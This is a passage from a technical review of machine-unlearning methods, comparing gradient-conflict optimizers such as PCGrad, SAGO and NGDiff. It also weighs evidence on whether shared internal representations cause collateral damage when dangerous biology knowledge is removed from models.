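The optimizer can also undo a projection. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately. With gradients of $(1, 1)$ for the neighbour and $(1, 3)$ for the target, the projected step is $(-1, 1)$. If the optimizer then doubles the change to the second weight, the step becomes $(-1, 2)$ and the neighbour loss rises by 1. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by including the optimizer's rescaling in their definition of a right angle.

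SAGO (sign-align gradient optimization), the rule by Xiao and colleagues that preserved most of Zephyr's MMLU score, treats each weight separately. It takes only the retention step when forgetting and retention would push the weight in opposite directions, and only the forgetting step otherwise. No weight therefore moves opposite to its retention step, even if the optimizer rescales each weight's update by a positive amount. This may be one reason SAGO works well.

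But SAGO can miss a harmless step. If the neighbour loss has gradient $(1, 1)$ and the forget loss has gradient $(1, 3)$, the goals disagree about both weights, so SAGO takes the retention step $(-1, -1)$. This lowers the forget loss by 4, making the model better at the target capability. PCGrad's step of $(-1, 1)$ would have raised the forget loss by 2 and left the neighbour loss unchanged. A model with billions of weights will have many on which the goals agree, so SAGO is unlikely to fail this completely, but it may still miss useful combinations of weights.

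### Giving both goals an equal say

Gradient conflict is not the only way one goal can damage the other. If the forget gradient is a hundred times longer than the retain gradient, it will dominate their sum. NGDiff (normalised gradient difference), from Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, divides each gradient by its length before combining them:

$$\frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|} - \frac{g_n}{\|g_n\|}.$$

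Unless the two gradients are parallel, a small enough step in this direction makes progress on both goals. NGDiff also sets its learning rate automatically. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss slightly ahead of and slightly behind the current weights, fits a parabola, and uses the step size at the parabola's lowest point.

Wu and Harandi's *MUNBa* treats forgetting and retention as two players bargaining over the direction of the step. It uses John Nash's bargaining solution, which chooses the direction that maximizes the product of the players' gains. Doubling the length of either gradient doubles this product for every direction, so it doesn't change which direction is best. We can therefore treat both gradients as having length 1, and by symmetry the best step lies halfway between the directions the players want. With two goals, this is the same direction as NGDiff's.

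The table compares the methods for a neighbour gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a forget gradient of $(0.6, 0.8)$. The changes in loss are first-order approximations per unit of step size.

| Method | Step | Change in neighbour loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | (0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 | +1 |
| EUPMU, tolerance 0.1 | (0.1, 0.8) | +0.1 | +0.70 |
| Projection alone, as in GRU | (0, 0.8) | 0 | +0.64 |
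| NGDiff | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | +0.40 |
| PCGrad or SAGO, as Xiao and colleagues use them | (−1, 0.8) | −1 | +0.04 |

In the last row, Xiao and colleagues' version of PCGrad adds an ordinary retention step to the projected step. In this example, the added step cancels almost all the forgetting. Changing the weights on the two steps can correct this, so conflict-resolving methods still need tuning.

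NGDiff and MUNBa also avoid a weakness of MGDA, whose step almost vanishes when the neighbour gradient is close to zero. Shrinking that gradient from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.01, 0)$ doesn't change the direction of their steps. When the forgetting and retention gradients are exactly opposed, MUNBa adds noise to the shorter one. Like GRU's new batches, this lets the run continue past a Pareto stationary point without finding a truly harmless step. Wu and Harandi report better trade-offs than earlier methods on image classifiers, image generators and CLIP, a model that links images to text, but they did not test a language model that generates text.

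### Solving one problem inside another

SAGO treats retention as the main goal. Xiao and colleagues describe BLUR, a method by Hadi Reisizadeh and colleagues, as giving priority to forgetting. *OFMU* (Asif and Amiri, 2025) does the same. Both set up a two-level problem, in which the solution to one problem limits the choices in the other. OFMU's inner problem is to raise the forget loss while making the forget and retain gradients less alike. Its outer problem is to find the lowest retain loss among the inner problem's solutions.

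Solving the inner problem fully before each outer step would take too long, so OFMU takes five or ten inner steps that increase forgetting, then one outer step that lowers the sum of the retain loss and a penalty, and repeats. The penalty is the squared length of the inner problem's gradient, which is zero at a solution. But the gradient is also zero where forgetting is at its lowest and the model is best at the target capability. Asif and Amiri acknowledge that the method may stop at a minimum, a maximum or neither, and they rely on the repeated forgetting steps to push it towards a maximum.

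Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, also try to reach weights where the two goals conflict less. Their method takes a trial retention step, evaluates the forgetting objective at the new weights, and uses the result to update the original weights. They prove that, for small trial steps, this favours weights where the two gradients agree. When they removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images from a classifier, their model differed from a retrained one by an average of 0.89 points across four measures, compared with 1.62 for the best older method. When they removed half the images, an older method called SalUn came closer to the retrained model than theirs did, at 2.18 points compared with 2.62.

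### How much damage SAGO and PCGrad prevented

The clearest results on language models come from Xiao and colleagues, who presented SAGO at ACL 2026. They removed dangerous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B using WMDP's forget text, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. MMLU accuracy fell from 59.8% to 26.7% when they added the gradients of SimNPO and the retain loss in the usual way, but only to 56.4% with PCGrad and 57.4% with SAGO. Accuracy on the dangerous questions was similar in all three cases, at 26.1%, 28.7% and 28.2%.

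The next table covers every model in their biology experiments that used a retain set. All except RMU and BLUR combine a forgetting method with an ordinary retain loss. "Plain sum" means that they simply added the two gradients. Their version of PCGrad projects the gradients separately for each part of the network, while the "global" version projects once across all the weights.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | A model that dominates it |
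|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | None |
| Gradient difference, PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | None |
| Gradient difference, SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | None |
| SimNPO, SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | None |
| SimNPO, PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | SimNPO, SAGO |
| NPO, SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | SimNPO, SAGO |
| NPO, PCGrad | 32.9 | 55.4 | SimNPO, SAGO |
| RMU with BLUR | 27.6 | 53.5 | Gradient difference, SAGO |
| Gradient difference, global PCGrad | 24.8 | 51.0 | Gradient difference, PCGrad |
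| RMU | 28.0 | 50.1 | Gradient difference, PCGrad |
| NPO, GRU | 26.2 | 42.1 | Gradient difference, PCGrad |
| NPO, plain sum | 30.5 | 38.2 | Gradient difference, PCGrad |
| SimNPO, plain sum | 26.1 | 26.7 | Gradient difference, PCGrad |
| Gradient difference, plain sum | 24.7 | 25.1 | Gradient difference, PCGrad |

If we count every WMDP score below chance as 25%, the same four models remain undominated. The order of the best three unlearned models is less certain. WMDP has about 1,270 biology questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Scores of 24.5% and 26.0% could therefore easily reflect the same level of forgetting.

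Some of the differences are much too large to be sampling error. Gradient difference with PCGrad left less dangerous knowledge than the plain sum with SimNPO and scored 26 points higher on MMLU. In computer security, where the plain sums did less damage, gradient difference with SAGO lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions from 44.4% to 26.2% and kept MMLU at 59.7%, almost exactly the original score.

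Xiao and colleagues also measured how strongly the two gradients conflicted during 100 steps of the computer security experiment. The average cosine between them, where positive values mean conflict, was 0.40 under gradient difference, 0.52 under PCGrad and 0.35 under SAGO. At a cosine of 0.52, the fastest harmless step still forgets 85% as fast as a step along the forget gradient. Batch noise makes the conflict look weaker than it is, so the true speed may be lower, but these measurements suggest that most of the steps did not have to harm the average of the retain set.

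The optimizers recovered much less of the neighbouring knowledge. Xiao and colleagues removed 50 famous people from Llama 3 8B at once and tested the model on RWKU's questions about related facts. The original model scored 85.1. After unlearning using SimNPO with a retain loss, it scored 44.9 with the plain sum, 53.5 with PCGrad and 56.9 with SAGO. SAGO recovered about 30% of the neighbour score lost with the plain sum, compared with 93% of the MMLU loss in the biology experiment.

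The two tests aren't directly comparable because they use different models and targets, and in RWKU the model writes its answers instead of choosing from a list. The retain set in the RWKU experiment consisted of pages about 50 other people, so it may have contained little about the neighbours. Xiao and colleagues don't report virology separately for the biology experiment, so we can't tell from their 57.4% whether SAGO protected the subject that RMU had damaged most.

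Forgetting wasn't perfectly matched on RWKU either. The score on the removed people, where lower means more forgetting, was 9.0 with the plain sum and 12.9 with SAGO. No model in Xiao and colleagues' results dominates this plain sum, although they write that SAGO "strictly dominates prior points" on this benchmark. The closest model, NPO with SAGO, forgot more, with a score of 5.4, but had a lower neighbour score of 41.7.

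### What success and failure can prove

The unlearned models in the biology experiment all started from the same Zephyr weights. When one forgets at least as much as another and keeps 26 more points on MMLU, the other model's extra 26 points of damage were avoidable. This is true whether PCGrad worked because it resolved conflicts, because it took smaller effective steps or because its settings happened to suit the task.

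The argument requires the two models' forgetting to be comparable. If the less damaged model only suppresses the knowledge, as K-FADE did, some of the reduction in damage may come from removing less. The developer should therefore match the models' forgetting both before and after an attempt to recover the knowledge.

A failed attempt to improve a trade-off tells us much less than a successful one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues report that adding their projection to SimNPO lowered accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions by only 0.36%, without harming MMLU. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the same addition reduced the amount of forgotten text an attacker could extract by up to 62% and increased general ability by up to 8%. Taken alone, the first result could mean that little avoidable damage remained, but it could equally mean that the retain batch left out the relevant subjects,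 that the settings were poor or that the run stalled. SAGO can also fail where PCGrad would find a harmless step, as the two-weight example showed.

### Would a well-tuned weighted sum do as well?

Research on multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, gives reason to doubt that these optimizers are better than a simple sum with well-chosen weights. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them, including PCGrad and MGDA, with training on the plain sum of the task losses. The experiments added standard techniques against overfitting, such as stopping early or penalising large network weights. None of the optimizers consistently beat the plain sum on image or reinforcement-learning tasks. In ten runs per method on a task of recognising two overlapping digits, the confidence intervals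 overlapped. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these optimizers had helped in earlier studies mainly by reducing overfitting.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate from English into both French and Chinese. They drew a trade-off curve for weighted sums by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. PCGrad, MGDA and three other optimizers produced points on the same curve. When they replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had much less data, a weighted sum beat all the special optimizers on both languages.

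The first result has a simple explanation. All five optimizers multiply each task's gradient by a single number and add the results, so each step is also a step on some weighted sum. In the two-weight example, PCGrad's projected step plus a retention step gives the forget gradient a weight of 1 and the neighbour gradient a weight of −1.6, because $(0.6, 0.8) - 1.6 \times (1, 0) = (-1, 0.8)$. Such an optimizer can therefore differ from an ordinary weighted sum only if its weights change during training. Xin and colleagues found that the weights barely changed in most runs.

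They also show how poor tuning can create a false improvement. Researchers often try only three widely spaced learning rates. When Xin and colleagues shifted such a grid up or down, the best score varied six to seven times as much as it did between random seeds. Repeating runs with the same settings would therefore not reveal that one method looked better only because of its learning rate. The special optimizers also slow training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Xin and colleagues got a better trade-off on both languages by using that time to train a larger model with a weighted sum.

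Later papers dispute how far this result extends. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that, in linear models too small to fit all the tasks, weighted sums generally can't reach the whole Pareto front, and in particular miss balanced trade-offs. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) acknowledges this limit but does not find it to be a problem in large experiments. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) suggests the limit may not apply to modern networks, which have many more parameters than the linear models in the proof. The practical objection to weighted sums, as *AutoScale* (2025) points out, is that finding good task weights usually takes several full training runs.

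The result is also harder to apply to unlearning. Xin and colleagues note that when every loss is convex, a weighted sum trained to completion can reach any point on the Pareto front. In unlearning, the goal is to raise the forget loss, which has no upper limit, and training usually stops after a short run. The outcome therefore depends on the path training takes, so a rule that changes the path could matter more than in ordinary training. SAGO and the version of PCGrad that projects each part of the network separately also weight the losses differently in different parts of the model, which a single fixed weight can't reproduce.

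Jin, Bu and colleagues compared NGDiff against fixed weights for removing a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. The first number in each cell shows how much of the removed authors' text the model could still reproduce, and the second shows how well it answered questions about the remaining authors. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Model | 0.9 on retention | 0.5 on retention | 0.1 on retention | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
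| Phi-1.5 | 0.81, 0.99 | 0.03, 0.31 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04, 0.43 | 0.00, 0.31 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.01, 0.32 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.41, 0.52 | 0.01, 1.00 |

NGDiff did far better on three of these models, but on Falcon a fixed weight of 0.9 nearly matched it. For Phi-1.5 and Llama, the most useful fixed weights probably lie between 0.5 and 0.9. Jin, Bu and colleagues plotted the full range of weights for Phi-1.5, and NGDiff still did better. Part of the advantage came from its automatic learning rate, which gave a retention score of 0.75 on Phi-1.5, compared with 0.61 for a learning rate chosen by hand. These results are good evidence that NGDiff is easier to use than a fixed weight, and moderate evidence that it reaches better trade-offs on added knowledge.

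The evidence for SAGO is weaker on this point. Xiao and colleagues started with equal weights and varied them mainly to match forgetting between methods. The plain sum with SimNPO destroyed nearly everything MMLU measures, so slightly less weight on forgetting might have saved much of it. Their RMU run also lost almost 10 points on MMLU. Li and colleagues' RMU run on the same model lost only one point, with 31.2% accuracy on the dangerous biology questions. SAGO's best model lost 2.4 points and scored 28.2% on those questions, so neither result dominates the other when MMLU is compared by points lost.

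GRU's tests on TOFU raise a similar concern. When Llama-2-7B had to forget a twentieth of the authors, GRU improved gradient ascent's forgetting score from −16.93 to −3.52, where 0 means the model is statistically close to one that never saw those authors. Wang and colleagues searched over twelve values of one GRU setting and seven of another, but used the same learning rate for every method on that model. On GEMMU, two of the oldest methods did best once each method's settings were searched separately.

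To settle the question for unlearning, researchers would have to search over both weights and learning rates for the plain sum, then compare its whole trade-off curve with those of SAGO and NGDiff on neighbouring knowledge. The answer would affect which method a developer should choose, but the old damage would be avoidable either way. If a well-tuned sum can match SAGO, the developer could have avoided the damage with an even simpler method.

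### Unlearning without retain data

All these methods need retain data to identify which steps do harm. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that a method that has only the trained model and the forget set can't, in general, produce the model that retraining without the forget set would give.

Suppose a learner stores only the smallest positive example in its training data and labels every number from there upwards as positive. One dataset has positive examples at 3, 5 and 10, and another at 3, 9 and 10. Both produce the same model, with its boundary at 3. If the developer deletes the example at 3, retraining would move the boundary to 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. An unlearning method that is given only the model and the number 3 has the same input in both cases, so it has to return the same boundary. If it returns 7, it is wrong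 by 2 either way.

Radić and colleagues extend this argument to randomized methods, which can spread their answers between 5 and 9 but then often give the wrong one. They also require the method to leave a model almost unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Otherwise, a method could always return the same useless model and trivially match its own output after retraining. For one standard classifier, the hard-margin support vector machine, the two retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no finite guarantee covers every dataset.

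The proof does not apply to models that memorise their training data, since the method could then read the retained examples from the model. Memorising the data can require far more memory than ordinary learning. For the simple learner above, storing enough to delete any $m$ examples takes roughly $m$ times as much information as storing the boundary.

This is a limit on the information available to the unlearning method, and it doesn't imply that forgetting must damage neighbouring capabilities. The ideal retrained model exists in each case, and a developer with the retained data could produce it. The theorem also concerns matching a retrained model for every possible dataset, which is stricter than removing one dangerous capability and keeping its neighbours useful. Large language models memorise some of their training text, so the exception may partly apply.

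In Xiao and colleagues' biology experiment, the three methods without a retain set all left MMLU between 24.7% and 30.8%. That fits the theorem, but gradient difference had a retain set and still scored 25.1%, so a lack of retain data can't be the whole explanation for the low scores. Retain data helped much more when PCGrad or SAGO used it to choose the update step.

Developers who lack the original training data can substitute other text. Wang and colleagues tried TRU, a version of GRU that uses only the forget set. When TRU removes one example, it treats the other forget examples as knowledge to protect, on the assumption that they share ordinary language and facts with the text worth keeping. When Llama-2-7B had to forget a tenth of the authors in TOFU, TRU left it with a general ability score of 0.47, compared with 0.29 for NPO without retain data and 0.61 for a retrained model. TRU's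 forgetting score was also better, at −4.92 compared with −8.70 for NPO. Some of the damage from methods without retain data is therefore avoidable too, though TRU still fell well short of retraining on both measures.

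## Testing whether shared representations cause the damage

In the optimizer experiments, better rules for combining gradients preserved most of the distant knowledge but much less of the neighbouring knowledge. Researchers often attribute the remaining damage to entanglement, the degree to which two capabilities share structure inside a model. If a model uses many of the same weights and activations for virology as for weapons research, disrupting one will probably disrupt the other. If entanglement is the cause, a developer could reduce the damage by training a model in which the two share less structure, without changing the unlearning algorithm.

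### Why a correlation is not enough

Early work inferred entanglement from the damage itself. In *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of invented authors, Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of them. Its answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, and its answers about real authors declined less. The paper takes this pattern as a sign of entanglement. But damage used as evidence of entanglement can't also show that entanglement causes the damage, so a test has to measure entanglement before unlearning.

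Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, show why closeness inside a model should matter. They analyse a linear model in which each example is a fixed list of numbers. After gradient ascent on one example, $x_f$, the loss on a retained example, $x_q$, exceeds that of a retrained model by about

$$c\,\sigma^2\,(x_q\cdot x_f)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c$ doesn't depend on $x_q$. A retained example whose dot product with the forgotten one is 0.8 therefore suffers 16 times as much extra loss as one whose dot product is 0.2. When they removed the digit 9 from an image classifier, the digits closest to 9 in its activations lost the most accuracy. *What Should LLMs Forget* found the same pattern in language models.

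The algorithm also affects the amount of damage to similar examples. One common method trains a classifier to give random labels to the images it should forget. Dolgova and Stich replaced the random labels with predictions from a small model trained on similar retained images. Starting from the same classifier, with the same entanglement, their method produced a result much closer to a retrained classifier, especially on images near the forget set.

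Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured entanglement before unlearning with a score that compares the spread within the two sets to the distance between them:

$$\frac{V_r + V_f}{\tfrac12\left(\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2 + \|\mu_f-\mu\|^2\right)}.$$

Here $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ are the average activations on the retain set, the forget set and all the data, and $V_r$ and $V_f$ are the average squared distances of each set's activations from that set's average. Suppose the activations are single numbers, at −1 and 1 for the retained examples and 3 and 5 for the forgotten ones. The score is $2/4 = 0.5$. If the forgotten examples move to 0 and 2, so that the two sets overlap, the score rises to $2/0.25 = 8$.

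Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores, and every algorithm they tried did worse on the high-scoring set than on the low-scoring one. But the sets contained different images, which could differ in other ways. For example, the classifier might have memorised some of the images more strongly, which Zhao and colleagues found also makes unlearning harder.

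*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) changes the algorithm by adding a training term that pushes the activations on forget text away from those on retain text. On a benchmark of news articles, this cut a measure of entanglement from 92.2 to 11.1 without reducing retained ability. But the added term also changes the updates in other ways, so the experiment can't show that lower entanglement caused any improvement.

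### Six models trained on the same text

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied the model. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment served as neighbouring knowledge. The retain set contained everything else, including history, geography and culture.

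To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking, which Igor Shilov and colleagues had designed to confine a capability to a few weights that a developer can then delete. Wybitul and colleagues left those weights in place. In each of the model's 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. A masked training step treats articles in three ways:

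- Biology articles update only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- The remaining articles update all the weights as usual.

One model was trained without masking, and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. In the model with masking throughout, articles labelled as biology never updated the weights outside the reserved part.

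Wybitul and colleagues then checked whether the masking had separated the subjects. They averaged the final-layer activations over each of 1,024 test passages and scaled the averages to the same length, which gave a cloud of points for each group of subjects. They compared the clouds using Zhao and colleagues' score and two other measures.

The other measures help because Zhao and colleagues' score depends heavily on the distance between averages. If retained examples lie at −1 and 1 and forgotten ones at −5 and 5, both averages are zero and the score is infinite, although the two sets don't overlap. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto many random lines, matches the points in order along each line and averages the squared distances between them. In this one-dimensional example it is 16. The third measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of points within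 each set with the similarity of points between sets.

On all three measures, biology moved away from the retained subjects as masking increased. The biggest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models split into three that were more entangled and three that were more separated. Biology also moved away from the neighbouring subjects, by about two thirds as much.

### Damage at equal forgetting

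Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to each model without using information about how it had been trained. The first was RMU, and the second was weighted gradient ascent, a version of gradient difference that acts most strongly on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. The third, weight divergence regularization, trains on the retain set while moving the weights as far as possible from their original values.

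They tried four to six settings for each method, with five random seeds per setting, and drew a separate trade-off curve for each model and method. They stopped a run once its forget loss was slightly above that of a model trained without biology articles.

The table compares the most separated models with the unmasked model after the forget loss had risen by 0.4. At that point, the typical probability given to each correct token in biology text had fallen by about a third.

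| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Lower on average, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the strongest result. Its trade-off curves formed the same two groups as the measures of entanglement, and the neighbouring subjects benefited even though the unlearning data didn't include them. Weight divergence regularization may have gained less because it never uses the forget set, so nothing directs its changes towards biology.

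The RMU results are less regular. The model with 20% masking belonged to the more entangled group, but RMU damaged its retained subjects about as little as those of the most separated models. Wybitul and colleagues trained only one model at each level of masking, so this could be a quirk of one training run. They also measured entanglement at the last layer, while RMU changed only the fifth to seventh layers, where the separation may have been different. They think RMU damaged neighbouring subjects too little to reveal any order among the models.

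At the same rise in forget loss, RMU damaged retained subjects about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization did. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered much more than separating the representations. RMU may have done better partly because it suppressed biology knowledge without removing it. The experiment can't rule this out, because it measured only the loss and didn't test whether the knowledge could be recovered.

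### How much of the cost belongs to the model

The same data and algorithm produced different trade-off curves on different models, so part of the damage from unlearning depended on the trained model rather than the subject matter. If the damage to history or chemistry had come entirely from what these subjects share with biology, it should have been the same in all six models. Under weighted gradient ascent, the most separated models avoided about three quarters of this damage.

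These figures are changes from each model's starting point, because the six models had different losses before unlearning. Suppose unlearning adds 0.04 to the retain loss of an ordinary model and 0.01 to that of a separated one. If masking had raised the separated model's retain loss by 0.05 before unlearning, its final loss would still be 0.02 higher than the ordinary model's. A developer choosing between the two would have to compare their final losses as well as the damage from unlearning.

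The experiment is good evidence that the model matters, but weaker evidence that entanglement is the reason. Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone and that masking may have altered other properties of the models. Most obviously, masking concentrates biology in a few weights, which might make it easier to remove even if the activations overlapped as much as before. Masking also separated the retained subjects from the neighbouring ones, though only about a quarter to a third as much as it separated them from biology. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that this happened because medical and environmental articles contain biology that the labels missed.

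It is also uncertain whether the result applies to dangerous biology. The target was all of biology, so it probably included ordinary articles on how viruses enter cells. The masking was also designed to keep medicine and chemistry separate from biology during training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a developer can separate weapons research from ordinary virology, or protect neighbouring subjects that nobody labelled in advance.

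The damage may have been avoidable even in the most entangled model. Wybitul and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods on it, and another method might do better.

### Well-connected facts

Facts within the target itself provide a different kind of evidence. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) made four language models forget the Harry Potter books or facts about US senators. They used a graph linking people, places and events mentioned together in the source text to estimate how well connected each question was.

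Their main score adds up a contribution from each entity named in a question, multiplied by 0.85 for each link between that entity and the nearest prominent one. A question that names Harry Potter and a character two links away scores $1 + 0.85^2 = 1.72$. The score describes the wording of the question and the source text, and doesn't measure how much structure two capabilities share inside the model.

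Before unlearning, the models were more likely to answer well-connected questions correctly, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on retained text, they were less likely to answer these questions correctly than poorly connected ones, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25 across every model and both subjects. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts depend on weights shared with many other target facts, so gradient ascent disrupts those weights repeatedly. The same mechanism could damage a harmless fact that shares weights with the target, but they didn't test this.

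The pattern depended on the algorithm. After another method, which trains the model to continue target text with generic text, the correlations stayed positive, between 0.16 and 0.33. The negative correlations are also weak, since even a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

Shah and colleagues tried to establish a causal link by rewriting questions to name more or fewer connected entities. Under gradient ascent, raising the connectivity score of poorly connected questions lowered recall from 13% to 4%, and lowering the score of well-connected questions raised recall from 37% to 62%. Both changes match the negative correlation. But before the rewriting, the well-connected questions had higher recall, contrary to the correlation. Rewriting also changes the hints a question gives and doesn't change the model's representations, so this test can't replace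 an experiment that changes the model.

### Mismatched text as a rival explanation

Some of the damage may come from a mismatch between the forget and retain data. For example, the forget set may contain long prose passages while the retain set contains short questions and answers. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) argues that this mismatch is an overlooked root cause of gradient conflict.

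They measured the gradients for three goals in the last three layers of Llama 3.2 3B: removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books, preserving neighbouring subjects, and resisting prompts designed to recover the removed knowledge. When the data was in mixed formats, the cosines between the gradients were only 0.04 to 0.08. After they rewrote all the data as questions and answers, the cosines became strongly positive, which in their convention means the goals agree.

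This shows that format affects the gradients, but a cosine near zero means the goals barely affect each other, not that they conflict. Zhong and colleagues' full method did well in later tests, but they didn't test the formatting without the method's new training objective and added contrasting examples. In computer security, accuracy on neighbouring questions still fell from 96.3% to 88.8% with the full method.

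Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, offer better evidence that style matters. They made Llama 3 8B forget ten famous people and adjusted four unlearning methods to reach similar levels of forgetting. When the forget set included a question about when J. K. Rowling was born, the model got worse at questions with the same structure, such as when Nelson Mandela was born, than at questions about other writers or people connected with Rowling. Including questions with that structure in the retain set best preserved the model's performance on them. With an ordinary retain loss, this beat other retain sets by an average of 14.7 percentage points.

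*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, gives a possible mechanism. Gradient ascent raises the loss on every token in a forget example, including ordinary words such as those in "who is the author". Training on the retain questions lowers the loss on these words again only if the questions use them, so otherwise the damage to ordinary language remains.

Varying the wording of the forget questions can also reduce the damage. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reworded the forget questions about TOFU's invented authors in many ways without changing their meaning. After unlearning, the score on the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 with the original wording. They attribute this partly to needing fewer steps to forget. Much of the damage in the original run was therefore avoidable with the same model and the same facts to forget.

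Other results suggest that style is only part of the problem. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), using matched neighbouring examples as the retain set instead of general Wikipedia text raised the neighbour score only from 0.564 to 0.584 with one method and from 0.603 to 0.616 with another. The two sets differed in subject as well as style. *Confess What You Know* (2026) identifies another mismatch, in which the forget set includes facts the model never learned. In its gradient ascent experiments, those examples caused most of the damage to retained knowledge.

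Mismatched styles can't explain the differences between Wybitul and colleagues' six models, because all six used the same Wikipedia text. But style and shared representations may work together. Questions with the same structure probably produce similar activations, and they often ask for the same kind of fact, such as a date of birth. When Chang and Lee reworded the test questions, performance still dropped more on those whose original structure matched the forget set, so the effect didn't depend only on the exact wording.

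### Separating the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the model and the style of the retain data independently. They could take Wybitul and colleagues' most entangled and most separated models and unlearn biology from each one twice, keeping the forget set as encyclopedia articles. The retain set would be articles in one run and the same facts rewritten as questions and answers in the other. They would need to tune each combination of model and retain style separately, then compare the damage at equal levels of forgetting.

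If shared representations are the main cause, the separated model should be damaged less with either retain set, and the retain set's style should make little difference. If mismatched text is the main cause, using articles for both sets should prevent most of the damage even in the entangled model. If separation helps much more when the styles differ, the two causes interact.

The researchers should test forgetting and retention with several kinds of question. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025), gradient ascent on Llama 3 reduced the probability of the target answers by nearly 50% on one type of task but by only 14.6% on another.

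This test would still not show whether masking works by reducing entanglement. To check that, the researchers could train more models with the same amount of masking, but reserve the weights for a random 3.7% of articles instead of biology. These models would have the side effects of masking without the separation of biology. If unlearning biology also did less damage to these models, the benefit would have come from masking itself.

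## Proving a minimum cost from overlapping activations

Wybitul and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model with less overlap between subjects suffers less damage, but it can't show that some damage is unavoidable. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) try to prove a minimum amount of damage for text-to-image models. They argue that if such a model represents horses and donkeys with overlapping activations, no method can reliably stop it from drawing horses without disturbing how it handles requests for donkeys. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of over 100 concepts, reports that erasing one concept from an image generator often spoils images of related ones.

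### The theorem

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, cross-attention layers pass information from the prompt to the developing image. Wang and colleagues record the output of one such layer at one step and average it over the image to get one list of numbers per prompt.

A concept's activation region is the set of these lists for all prompts that produce a picture of the concept. They widen each region to include every point within a fixed distance $\rho$ of it. The theorem then uses four quantities:

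- $\kappa$, the overlap coefficient, is the share of the target's widened region that also lies in the widened region of some other concept. It is unrelated to the hardness $\kappa$ in Chen and colleagues' gradient test.
- $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- $L$ limits how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations move. If $L$ is 0.1, moving them a distance of 2 changes the probability by at most 0.2.
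- $\gamma$ is the average distance by which the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, with every concept counting equally.

The theorem is

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

For horses, Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ at 0.81 and $L$ at 0.174. If the edited model may draw a horse at most 5% of the time, each horse activation has to move by at least $0.95/0.174$, or about 5.5. The average movement for other concepts is at least $0.81 \times 5.5$, or about 4.4. This minimum falls to about 1.5 for castles, which have an overlap of 0.27, and to zero when there is no overlap.

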